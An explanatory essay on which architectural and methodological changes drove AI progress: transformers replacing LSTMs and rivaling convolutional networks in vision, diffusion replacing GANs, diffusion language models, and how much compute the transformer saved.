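Vaswani and colleagues kept the encoder, the decoder and the attention between them, but replaced the recurrent layers inside each with attention. Each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel (eight in the standard model). With a single head, BLEU was 0.9 points below the best setting. After attention, a small fully connected network processes each position separately. Attention alone ignores word order, so shuffling the words of a sentence would only shuffle the outputs. To mark each token's position, the model adds a pattern of sine and cosine values to its vector.

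In a recurrent layer, information from the first word of a 50-word sentence passes through 49 updates before it reaches the last. An attention layer connects the two in one step, but it compares every pair of tokens, so its work grows with the square of the length. For n tokens with vectors of length d, the work is proportional to n²d, compared with nd² for a recurrent layer. With vectors of length 512, attention needs about a tenth as much arithmetic as a recurrent layer at 50 tokens, but ten times as much at 5,120.

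The table gives the BLEU scores and training compute that Vaswani and colleagues reported for single models. GNMT, Google's translation system, and the mixture-of-experts model were both recurrent.

| Model | English–German BLEU | Compute (10¹⁸ FLOPs) | English–French BLEU | Compute (10¹⁸ FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 23 | 39.92 | 140 |
| Mixture-of-experts | 26.03 | 20 | 40.56 | 120 |
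| ConvS2S (convolutional) | 25.16 | 9.6 | 40.46 | 150 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 23 | 41.8 | 23 |

On English–German, even the smaller transformer beat every earlier system, including combinations of several models, with about a third of ConvS2S's compute. On English–French, which had eight times as many sentence pairs, the smaller transformer had the lowest score in the table, and only the larger one set a record, after training for 3.5 days on eight graphics processors. Vaswani and colleagues estimated compute by multiplying training time by the number and speed of the chips, so the figures include idle time and reflect how well each architecture suited the hardware as well as how much arithmetic it needed.

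A month before the transformer appeared, *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2017) introduced ConvS2S, a translation model that could also train in parallel because it had no recurrence. It beat the recurrent winner of a 2016 English–Romanian contest by up to 1.9 BLEU. In a convolutional network, though, distant words can influence each other only through several layers.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives clearer evidence that direct access to earlier words matters. It compared LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, trained on the same web text in passages of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers with the same number of parameters. They fell behind on later tokens because they stopped benefiting from additional context, while the transformers continued to improve. A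 fixed-size memory should produce this pattern. By contrast, changing the transformer's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 affected loss only slightly.

The compute used by attention grows with the square of passage length, but this was not yet a serious obstacle. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the ratio of the compute that depends on passage length to the rest is n/(12d), where n is the number of tokens in the passage and d is the length of the model's vectors. For a model with vectors of length 1,600 and passages of 1,024 tokens, that is about 5%. At 100,000 tokens, the part that depends on passage length would be more than five times the rest. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that a modern recurrent design compares better with transformers as passages get longer. Estimates of how much the original switch to transformers reduced compute range from about 7 times (Ho and colleagues)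 to about 77 times at 2017 scales (Gundlach and colleagues).

### Images as sequences of patches

Applying attention to every pixel of a 224×224 image would mean comparing 2.5 billion pairs of pixels. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) instead cut the image into patches of 16×16 pixels. This gives 196 patches of 768 numbers each and reduces the number of pairs to about 38,000. Their vision transformer (ViT) turns each patch into a vector, adds a learned vector for its position, and processes the sequence with an almost unchanged text transformer. Apart from the patches, the network has almost no built-in information about which parts of an image are neighbors.

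ViT's results depended heavily on the amount of training data. When trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images without strong measures against overfitting, it scored a few points below ResNets of similar size. On subsets of JFT-300M, Google's private collection of about 300 million labeled images, a small ViT did much worse than a 50-layer ResNet with 9 million images but better with 90 million or more. On the full collection, ViTs needed a half to a quarter of the compute that ResNets did to reach the same average accuracy on five tasks. The largest ViT scored 88.55% on ImageNet, about the same as the previous record of 88.5%, and took roughly a fifth of the chip time to train.

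When trained on enough images, ViT apparently learned some of the structure that is built into convolutional networks. Its learned position vectors were most similar for neighboring patches and reflected the rows and columns of the image. In the lowest layers, some attention heads drew mainly on nearby patches, much as a convolutional filter does, while others drew on most of the image.

### Better architecture or better recipe?

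Vision transformers also came with new training recipes. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, separated the effects of recipe and architecture by changing a 50-layer ResNet step by step. They compared it with Swin-T, a vision transformer that limits attention to small windows of the image and had an accuracy of 81.3% on ImageNet. A modern recipe alone raised the ResNet's accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%, closing about half the gap with Swin-T.

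Liu and colleagues then borrowed design choices from Swin-T but left out attention. Redistributing the layers raised accuracy to 79.4%. Using filters that each process a single channel, and adding channels, raised it to 80.5% but required more computation. Enlarging the filters to 7×7 helped offset a temporary loss after other changes, and removing most of the nonlinear functions added 0.7 points. The final network, ConvNeXt, reached 82.0% with about as much computation as Swin-T. They said none of these ideas was new to convolutional networks, but nobody had combined them before.

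ConvNeXt also performed well with more data. After training on about 14 million images, a large version scored 87.5%, compared with 87.3% for a Swin transformer of the same size. Liu and colleagues rebuilt ConvNeXt in the uniform layout of the original ViT, and its scores were within 0.2 points of ViT's at all three sizes.

That left open whether transformers would pull ahead at the largest scales. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues argued that few studies had tested this fairly, because many compared vision transformers with the original ResNet and the best transformers had used far more compute than any convolutional network. They trained NFNet, a convolutional network, on about 4 billion images without changing its architecture.

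| Model | Type | ImageNet top-1 accuracy | Training time (TPU-v4 core hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 90.3% | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 90.2% | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 90.3% | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 90.45% | 280,000 |

An extra form of data augmentation in the last stage of training raised NFNet to 90.4%. The match is close but not exact, because the transformers had trained on an earlier version of the dataset with about 3 billion images, the training times are estimates, and Smith and colleagues had optimized NFNet for this type of chip. All these scores are also near the level at which wrong labels make ImageNet accuracy uninformative, so a real difference could be hard to see.

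Even so, vision transformers owed much of their early lead to better training and to design details that worked equally well with convolution. Attention has no clear advantage in image classification at equal compute. Combining attention and convolution may work better than using either alone. *CoAtNet* (2021) reported 90.88% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet for a network with both, compared with 90.45% for the vision transformer ViT-G/14.

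### The "Bitter Lesson"

A popular explanation for the transformer's success is that it assumes less about its data. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit growing compute eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. In his account, built-in knowledge helps at first, but progress levels off until someone scales up search or learning. In chess, for example, where researchers had tried to encode an understanding of the game, massive search defeated Kasparov in 1997. Sutton did not mention transformers, and he counted vision networks that kept little built-in knowledge beyond convolution as a success for general methods. ViT went further by dropping most of convolution too, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias."

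ViT's need for more data and its later lead over ResNets fit this account, but the comparisons with better convolutional networks do not. Swin moved back toward convolution by limiting attention to nearby patches, which made transformers more practical for high-resolution images. *CoAtNet*'s result suggests that convolution can still help even when a model is trained on 3 billion images. A training recipe can also supply knowledge that the architecture lacks. For example, cropping or distorting training images teaches a network that these changes don't affect what an object is.

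Smith and colleagues also cite the "Bitter Lesson", but to argue that compute and data matter most for any sensibly designed network. ViT and NFNet roughly tied, as expected if only compute and data mattered, whereas ViT should have won if fewer assumptions always won at scale. But if only compute and data mattered, LSTMs should also have kept up with transformers in text, and they did not. The transformer's advantage in text did not always depend on large amounts of data, since on a parsing task with only 40,000 training sentences a transformer scored 91.3, while an earlier recurrent network had scored 88.3. The LSTM's limited access to earlier words explains its defeat better than an excess of human knowledge, because it had no more knowledge of grammar built in than the transformer did.

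### The "Hardware Lottery"

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, proposed that some ideas win because they suit the available hardware and software rather than because they are better. Most of the algorithms behind deep learning had existed for decades before researchers found that graphics processors, built for video games, were good at multiplying matrices. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors. Hooker's example of an idea that may have lost for hardware reasons is the capsule network, designed to fix weaknesses of convolution such as its difficulty with rotated objects. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the chips that most researchers use for deep learning.

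Hardware clearly influenced the transformer's design. Bahdanau and colleagues had used a small network to score the relevance of each word. Vaswani and colleagues chose dot products because highly optimized matrix multiplication made them much faster, even though the two methods need similar amounts of arithmetic in theory. Unscaled dot products worked less well for long vectors, so the attention formula divides them by √d.

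Hardware alone can't explain why transformers displaced LSTMs. ConvS2S also trained in parallel and still lost to the transformer, and LSTMs made worse use of long passages even with the same number of parameters and the same training text. Hardware explains even less in vision, because convolution also runs well on graphics processors. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Hardware may matter more for the transformer's future rivals. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimized for transformers could hold back alternatives, such as diffusion models for text.

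### One design for every kind of data

A transformer needs only a sequence of vectors, which can come from words, image patches or both. Smith and colleagues saw no strong evidence that vision transformers were more accurate than convolutional networks in a fair comparison, but acknowledged the practical benefit of using similar components for different kinds of data. Vision transformers could also reuse software written for text. Earlier vision models based on attention had used specialized attention patterns that were hard to run efficiently. Dosovitskiy and colleagues stayed close to the text transformer so they could use its fast implementations almost unchanged.

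None of these studies measured how much sharing one design across text and images contributed to the switch. A shared design is still the most plausible explanation in vision, because it would favor transformers even if they were only about as accurate as convolutional networks. Improvements in transformer software or chips for text could help vision as well. Convolution could also have become the shared design after ConvS2S applied it to translation, but the transformer outperformed ConvS2S a month later.

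## What did diffusion models change, and are they an architecture at all?

A diffusion model is a training objective combined with a procedure for generating samples, and it can use either a convolutional network or a transformer. The switch to diffusion in image generation was therefore a different kind of change from the switch to transformers, which are an architecture. Diffusion replaced generative adversarial networks (GANs) as the usual way to generate images. In text, it now competes with generating one token at a time, but both methods use transformers.

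### Two networks in contest

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced GANs in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). One network, the generator G, turns a list of random numbers z into an image. A second network, the discriminator D, estimates the probability that an image is real. Both train on the same quantity:

V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is over real images x and the second over generated ones. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise V and the generator's to lower it. If the discriminator gives a fake a 10% chance of being real, the second term is log 0.9, or −0.11. If the generator improves the fake until the discriminator gives it a 50% chance, the term falls to log 0.5, or −0.69. After training, the generator produces an image in a single pass.

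In theory, the contest ends when the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones. However, as *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains, the proof assumes that training can change the two networks' outputs directly. Real training changes only their weights, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

GANs were unstable because each network's target moved whenever the other improved. They also tended to produce too little variety (mode collapse). Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, explain that the standard loss rewards the generator for moving its images just past the boundary between fake and real, even if they all end up alike. On a test dataset with 1,000 equally common kinds of image, an early GAN produced only 99, while StyleGAN2, a leading GAN of 2020, produced 940.

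### Adding noise and learning to remove it

Diffusion training needs only one network. It adds random noise to a real image and trains the network to work out what the noise was. The noisy image at step t is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t) · ε

where x_0 is the original image and ε is noise drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The number ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t rises, so the image gradually gives way to noise.

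*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) used 1,000 steps. Each step t mixes in a little fresh noise with variance β_t, which rises linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02, and ᾱ_t is the product of (1 − β) over all steps up to t. For example, a fairly bright pixel might have the value 0.6, on a scale from −1 (black) to 1 (white), and the random draw for ε might be −0.5.

| Step t | ᾱ_t | Weight on image | Weight on noise | Noisy pixel |
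|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9999 | 1.000 | 0.010 | 0.595 |
| 250 | 0.524 | 0.724 | 0.690 | 0.089 |
| 500 | 0.079 | 0.280 | 0.960 | −0.312 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.006 | 1.000 | −0.496 |

At step 250, for example, the calculation is 0.724 × 0.6 + 0.690 × (−0.5) = 0.089. The formula gives the result for any step directly, so training can pick a step at random without simulating the earlier ones.

The network receives the noisy image x_t and the step number t and predicts the added noise ε. Its loss is the squared error of that prediction, ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖², where ε_θ is the network's output. If the true noise for this pixel is −0.5 and the network predicts −0.3, the squared error is 0.04. Rearranging the noising formula turns the prediction into an estimate of the original pixel, here (0.089 + 0.690 × 0.3) / 0.724 = 0.41, compared with the true value of 0.6.

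The network cannot do this perfectly, because many different images could have produced the same noisy one. The squared error is smallest when it predicts the average of the possibilities, so a jump straight from pure noise to a finished image would give a blur. Sampling therefore starts from pure noise and goes backwards in small steps:

x_(t−1) = (x_t − β_t/√(1−ᾱ_t) · ε_θ) / √(1−β_t) + σ_t·z

Here z is fresh random noise and σ_t sets its size. With the prediction of −0.3, the step back from 250 to 249 moves the pixel only from 0.089 to 0.092 before the fresh noise goes in. Every step runs the whole network, so generating an image takes 1,000 passes, compared with one for a GAN.

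In return, training is much steadier than a GAN's, because the target stays fixed when no opponent is learning at the same time. The loss also covers every training image, so a network that ignores some kinds of image has a higher loss, whereas a GAN's generator may never produce them.

### How diffusion overtook GANs

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed the method in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015), which borrowed from physics the idea of gradually destroying structure. In 2020, Ho, Jain and Abbeel showed that the method could generate high-quality images, which they said nobody had shown before.

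The usual measure of quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A trained image classifier converts real and generated images into lists of features, and FID compares the average and spread of the two sets. Lower is better, and both poor images and missing variety raise the score. On CIFAR-10, the dataset of tiny images, Ho, Jain and Abbeel reached an FID of 3.17, compared with 14.73 for BigGAN, a well-known GAN from 2018. The best GAN, a version of StyleGAN2, scored 3.26, or 2.67 when it also had the category labels.

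Much of the success of diffusion models came from the training objective. The theory behind diffusion gives some noise levels more weight in the loss than others. "Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models" reports an FID (a measure of image quality where lower is better) of 13.51 on CIFAR-10 with those weights and 3.17 with equal weights. Equal weights put less emphasis on nearly clean images, where removing the noise is easy, and more on the harder cases.

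Results on ImageNet, which has larger images, took another year. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) compared their diffusion model with BigGAN-deep, a deeper version of BigGAN. In the table, recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones, so it measures variety.

| Image size | BigGAN-deep FID | Diffusion FID, no guidance | Diffusion FID, with guidance | BigGAN-deep recall | Diffusion recall, with guidance |
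|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128×128 | 6.02 | 5.91 | 2.97 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 256×256 | 6.95 | 10.94 | 4.59 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| 512×512 | 8.43 | 23.24 | 7.72 | 0.29 | 0.42 |

Guidance uses a separate classifier during sampling. At each step, the classifier calculates how to change the picture slightly to make it look more like the requested category, and the sampler shifts the picture in that direction. This makes images more convincing but less varied, a trade-off GANs could already make. Dhariwal and Nichol also improved the network by adding more attention and using BigGAN's blocks for shrinking and enlarging the image grid. Together, these changes lowered FID from 13.2 to 10.2 in tests on the smallest images. But at the two larger sizes, the improved network still scored worse than BigGAN-deep until they added guidance.

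The diffusion model did not clearly beat GANs on every measure. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* also listed a GAN with an FID of 3.36 at the smallest size, close to the diffusion model's 2.97. BigGAN-deep's images were slightly more realistic by the paper's measure of fidelity, and it was far faster, because the diffusion model took 250 steps per image. With 25 steps, the diffusion model still scored 5.44 at 256×256, better than BigGAN-deep.

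### From U-Net to transformer

Ho, Jain and Abbeel removed the noise with a U-Net, a mostly convolutional network that shrinks the image grid in stages and then enlarges it. Shortcuts between layers with the same grid size carry fine detail past the compressed middle. The blocks are like those in a ResNet, with a few attention layers between them. Dhariwal and Nichol kept this general design.

Diffusion is not an architecture, because a diffusion model's U-Net can be replaced without giving up diffusion. In *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, Peebles and Xie (2022) replaced it with a transformer and kept the noise schedule and most of the training settings from Dhariwal and Nichol's model. Their diffusion transformer (DiT) works on a compressed version of the image. A separate convolutional network, trained in advance, turns a 256×256 color image into a 32×32 grid with four values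 per position, which has 48 times fewer numbers than the image. DiT cuts this grid into 2×2 patches and processes the resulting 256 tokens much as a vision transformer would. After the last denoising step, the convolutional network turns the grid back into pixels.

DiT reached an FID of 2.27 on ImageNet at 256×256, better than any earlier diffusion model, and larger versions consistently did better than smaller ones. Peebles and Xie concluded that the U-Net's inductive bias was "not crucial." The improvement over Dhariwal and Nichol's 4.59 can't be credited to the transformer alone, because DiT also benefited from the compressed images and a newer form of guidance. Design details still mattered, since changing how the network received the step number and category almost halved the FID measured partway through training.

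Other combinations work too. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) used a transformer in a GAN. *On the Design of One-step Diffusion via Shortcutting Flow Paths* (2025) lists FID scores for older GANs and for MAR-H, an autoregressive image model. Small differences in how researchers calculate FID can change the scores, so only the larger gaps below mean much.

| Model | Generative method | Main network | Steps per image | FID, ImageNet 256×256 |
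|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep (2018) | GAN | Convolutional | 1 | 6.95 |
| Dhariwal and Nichol's model (2021) | Diffusion | U-Net | 250 | 4.59 |
| StyleGAN-XL (2022) | GAN | Convolutional | 1 | 2.30 |
| DiT-XL/2 (2022) | Diffusion | Transformer | 250 | 2.27 |
| MAR-H (2024) | Autoregressive | Transformer | 256 | 1.55 |
| GAT-XL/2 (2025) | GAN | Transformer | 1 | 2.18 |

Diffusion is not an architecture, and neither is a GAN. The rise of diffusion still counts as a paradigm shift because it replaced the field's generative method. Diffusion models' move from U-Nets to transformers was a separate, architectural change. It is debatable whether that was a second paradigm shift, since U-Nets already contained attention layers. According to *Generative Models* (2026), diffusion transformers are now a dominant family and underlie OpenAI's video generator Sora and the image generator Stable Diffusion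 3.

### Flow matching

Later work changed the path from noise to image as well. In rectified flow, a common form of flow matching that Xingchao Liu, Chengyue Gong and Qiang Liu published in 2023, the noisy image lies on a straight line between the original and the noise:

x_t = (1 − t)·x_0 + t·ε

Here t runs from 0 to 1, and the network predicts the direction of the line, ε − x_0. For the same pixel value of 0.6 and noise draw of −0.5, the halfway point is 0.05 and the direction is −0.5 − 0.6 = −1.1. Moving back half the length of the line gives 0.05 + 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.6, the original value.

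One step would be enough if the network's prediction were perfect, but the network again has to average over many possible images. The direction it predicts therefore changes during sampling, which still takes several steps, though often fewer than in the original diffusion method. Flow matching can use the same networks as diffusion, and Stable Diffusion 3 combines it with a transformer.

Researchers have since trained models to turn noise into an image in a single step. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) reports a one-step FID of 1.29 on ImageNet at 256×256, better than most diffusion models that take up to 250 steps. GANs have lost the speed advantage they had in 2021, at least on this benchmark.

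### Was the GAN plateau a result of neglect?

By 2021, GANs had stalled on ImageNet at 256×256, as measured by FID. BigGAN-deep was three years old, and Dhariwal and Nichol still treated it as the model to beat. StyleGAN-XL then lowered the best GAN score to 2.30 in 2022, which suggests that GANs had not reached their limit. That score may overstate the improvement, because StyleGAN-XL's discriminator used a classifier trained on ImageNet, and FID relies on such a classifier too. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that this overlap can lower FID without making the images look better to people.

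Huang and colleagues argue that GANs fell behind partly because their networks were out of date. Diffusion models had adopted modern residual blocks and attention, while StyleGAN still resembled a GAN design from 2015. To test this, they stripped StyleGAN2 of its many special tricks and rebuilt it with a new loss and a modern convolutional design. They trained each version briefly on photographs of faces:

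| Version | FID |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| Without its special features | 12.46 |
| With the new loss | 11.65 |
| With residual blocks and other modern design choices | 9.95 |
| With wider, rearranged blocks | 7.05 |

About 85% of the improvement over the stripped version came from changes to the network, but the new loss made those changes possible. This loss scores each fake relative to a real image and penalizes the discriminator if small changes to either image alter its output too sharply. In a separate test with a small ResNet, training diverged with the type of loss used in StyleGAN. With the new loss, training was stable and the network produced all 1,000 kinds of image in the test dataset.

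After full training, the new model, R3GAN, had an FID of 2.75 on the faces, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2 and 4.98 for a diffusion model that took 200 steps. On 64×64-pixel ImageNet images, it scored 2.09 in one step, while a strong diffusion model from 2022 scored 2.23 in 79 steps. Its images were still slightly less varied than those of many diffusion models.

Neglect therefore explains part of the plateau. The relativistic loss dates from 2018, so researchers could have tried something like R3GAN before diffusion took over. But GANs were also unstable, which was one reason researchers stopped updating them. Huang and colleagues did not test R3GAN on larger ImageNet images or on generating images from text. *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (2026), which also tries to revive GANs, concedes that they have often scaled less well than diffusion and autoregressive models.

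Autoregressive models have been the stronger challenge to diffusion in image generation. MAR-H beat DiT on ImageNet, but it is partly a diffusion model itself, since it uses a small diffusion network to generate the content of each patch.

### Diffusion models for text

Most diffusion language models mask words instead of adding small amounts of noise, as image models do with pixels, because there are no intermediate values between two words. For each training text, masked diffusion picks a random number t between 0 and 1 and masks each token with probability t. A transformer then predicts the masked tokens from the visible ones on both sides. This resembles BERT's training, except that the share of masked tokens varies from almost none to all, so the trained model can generate text from a fully masked sequence.

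To generate text, the model starts with a row of masked tokens and predicts them all at once. It keeps the most probable predictions and repeats the process with those tokens visible. Keeping several tokens per pass saves time but can cause conflicts. If a sentence could end in either "New York" or "Los Angeles," a model that fills both positions in one pass might write "New Angeles." Keeping one token per pass avoids this but loses most of the speed.

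The potential speedup arises because chips compute much faster than they read memory. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, estimate that Nvidia's H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. An autoregressive model serving one user has to read all its weights to produce each token, which leaves most of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle. A diffusion model can work on 32 tokens each time it reads its weights. When a chip serves hundreds of users at once, an autoregressive model can also use each read for all of them, so the diffusion model's advantage should shrink.

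Early results from diffusion language models were encouraging. LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2025, matched Meta's Llama 3 model of the same size, according to *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, an essay on possible successors to the transformer. LLaDA also beat GPT-4o at recalling text in reverse order, where a model trained only from left to right is at a disadvantage. Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion generated 1,479 tokens per second.

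However, diffusion models need more training compute than autoregressive models. A widely cited estimate was that masked diffusion needs 16 times as much to predict text equally well. Wang and colleagues trained about 1,700 models and found that the gap depends heavily on the setup. The table gives the gap at 10²⁰ FLOPs, with each row adding a change to the setup in the row above.

| Setup | Compute relative to an autoregressive model |
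|---|---|
| Diffusion over the whole text, scored with an upper bound on the loss | 17.8× |
| Same models, scored with the exact loss | 12.8× |
| Text generated in blocks of 32 tokens | 9.6× |
| Separate networks for finished and masked text | 7.8× |
| Blocks of 8 tokens | 4.6× |
| Blocks of 4 tokens | 3.0× |

In block diffusion, the model writes blocks of tokens from left to right and uses diffusion only within each block. Nearly all large diffusion language models now work this way. Block diffusion narrows the gap with autoregressive models partly by being more like them, since with one-token blocks it is ordinary next-token prediction. Small blocks limit how many tokens the model can produce per pass. The exact loss assumes that the model reveals one token at a time, so it does not capture mistakes from revealing several at once.

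Scale alone seems unlikely to close the gap soon. In the fitted scaling laws, loss falls at similar rates for both methods, and the gap was almost unchanged in a check at three times the compute. These training runs are still small, using roughly the compute that a billion-parameter model needs.

Diffusion models seem to do better than autoregressive ones when text is scarce. In studies first released in 2025, Prabhudesai and colleagues and Ni and colleagues trained both kinds of model repeatedly on the same data. Wang and colleagues report that the diffusion models eventually overtook the autoregressive ones. A likely reason is that each pass over the data hides different words, which gives a diffusion model new prediction problems, while an autoregressive model gets the same problems every time. If developers run short of new text before they run short of compute, this advantage could matter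 more than the extra compute needed to train diffusion models.

The most capable commercial example is Mercury 3, which Inception released in October 2026. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* describes it as more than 40 times the size of the first Mercury. It generates 1,068 tokens per second and outperformed OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 on a range of benchmarks, while running four to eight times faster. Its predecessor, Mercury 2.5, was less competitive. Artificial Analysis' *Mercury 2.5 Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gave it 12 points on an index of model ability, just below the median of 13 for its price class, but ranked it second of 175 models for speed.

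Luna and Haiku are small models built for speed. *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics* (Hiner, 2026) places Mercury 3 level with the low and middle tiers of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. One customer found that Mercury 3 completed half of 50 web-navigation tasks, significantly more than the larger GPT-6.1 Sol, but the sample is small and covers only one kind of work. In late 2026, diffusion is therefore competitive where speed matters most, but the strongest language models are still autoregressive.

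## How much of AI's progress came from new architectures?

Most of the progress in language models since 2012 came from training them with more compute, and the rest came from better methods and data. The most important single change among these was probably the switch from LSTMs to transformers, the only clear paradigm shift in text. Estimates of the compute it saves range from about 7-fold to more than 1,000-fold because they refer to models of very different sizes and rest on different assumptions. Since 2019, better training data may have contributed more than changes to the models.

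### A gain that grows with scale

Suppose an old method has a reducible loss of a·C^(−α) and a new one has b·C^(−β), where C is training compute. The compute-equivalent gain function f(C) follows from setting the old method's loss at a budget of C equal to the new method's loss at C/f:

a·C^(−α) = b·(C/f)^(−β)

Solving this for C/f gives (b/a)^(1/β)·C^(α/β), and dividing C by the result gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1−α/β)

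The gain therefore grows with compute whenever β is larger than α.

Gundlach and colleagues fitted the loss of their LSTMs as 1.9 + 39.7·C^(−0.067) and the loss of their modern transformers as 1.9 + 86.2·C^(−0.093), where C is training compute and 1.9 is the irreducible loss. According to these fits, an LSTM trained with compute C uses f(C) times as much compute as a transformer that reaches the same loss, where f(C) is about 0.00024·C^0.28.

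| LSTM compute (FLOPs) | Reducible loss | Transformer compute for the same loss | Gain f(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 3.36 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2.88 | 7 × 10¹⁵ | 14 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.81 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 93 |
| 10²² | 1.33 | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 340 |

Only the first two rows are within or near the range of the experiments. Below about 10¹³ FLOPs, the formula gives a gain of less than 1, so the LSTM would be the better choice.

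The table calculates the gain from the LSTM's compute budget. If the calculation starts from the transformer's budget C instead, an LSTM would need (a/b)^(1/α)·C^(β/α−1) times as much compute to match the transformer. For a transformer trained with 10²² FLOPs, this ratio is about 3,200, nearly ten times the 340 in the table's last row, although both numbers come from the same two curves. Gundlach and colleagues define the gain using the old method's budget but calculate their headline figures using the new model's, which makes those figures larger.

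### Estimates from published models

Ho and colleagues inferred the rate of progress mostly from other researchers' published results. They used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with a known size, amount of training data and score on Wikipedia text or the Penn Treebank. They fitted the scaling law L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b to these models, but modified it so that each parameter (N) and each training token (D) counts for more in later years, by a fixed percentage per year. In the formula, a model from 2020 is therefore equivalent to a larger model from 2015 trained on more text.

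Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months. At that rate, the efficiency gain from 2014 to 2023 would be about 22,000-fold, but they warned that they had not observed a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, and they attributed 60–95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and datasets and 5–40% to algorithms.

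To estimate the transformer's share, Ho and colleagues modeled its effect as a constant that multiplies the reducible loss. The fitted constant lowered the loss by only about 5%, but in this fit loss falls so slowly with compute that the same reduction would otherwise take several times the compute. The first version of the study estimated the transformer's gain as equivalent to 7.2 times the compute. The version presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024 raised the estimate to 9.6 times, with a 90% confidence interval of 4.3 to 34.5. Because gains multiply, their shares add up only on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the transformer accounts for 20% of the 22,000-fold gain in the first version and 23% in the second.

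Gundlach and colleagues quote a much larger figure, 60-fold, from the same study. It probably comes from Hernandez and Brown, whom Ho and colleagues cite for finding that a transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute. That result covers one translation task and does not come from the fit to 231 models.

Whitfill (2025) raised a more basic problem in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. In reality, some have better methods than others, and developers choose how much data and compute to use partly based on how good their methods are. If the developers with the best methods also train on the most data, the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to the data, and the estimate of progress is too low. If developers with better methods use less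 data because they need less, the estimate is too high. In Whitfill's simulations with true progress of 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between methods and data produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%.

There is some evidence that the estimate is too high. Experiments that kept the methods fixed found an exponent for data of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues found about 0.04. The estimated yearly rate of progress is inversely proportional to this exponent, so Whitfill suggested, as a first pass, that the rate could be nine times too high. Dividing the yearly growth rate by nine would reduce the total gain from 22,000-fold to about threefold, which is less than researchers have measured directly on small models. Selection bias is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference between the exponents, and Whitfill noted that the two studies could differ for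 many other reasons. Anson Ho still called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends.

### Testing the changes one at a time

Experiments avoid this bias because the researcher decides how much compute each method gets. Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

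| Change | Kind of change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling values before each block instead of after it | Architecture | 1.87 |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, instead of plain gradient descent | Recipe | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding, which makes attention depend on the distance between tokens, instead of sine and cosine patterns | Architecture | 1.44 |
| A newer nonlinear function (SwiGLU) | Architecture | 1.17 |
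| A simpler method of rescaling (RMSNorm) | Architecture | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Recipe | Under 1.05 |

These gains are small, and their combined effect is smaller than multiplying them would suggest. Four of the changes would give a 3.55-fold gain if their effects multiplied, but when Gundlach and colleagues reversed all four at once, the difference was only 1.33-fold. For the whole path from an LSTM to a modern transformer, multiplying the separate gains gives a 21.7-fold improvement, but a direct comparison gives 7.9-fold. They compare reversing one change at a time to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would perform worse there than in a Model T because the other parts no longer suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

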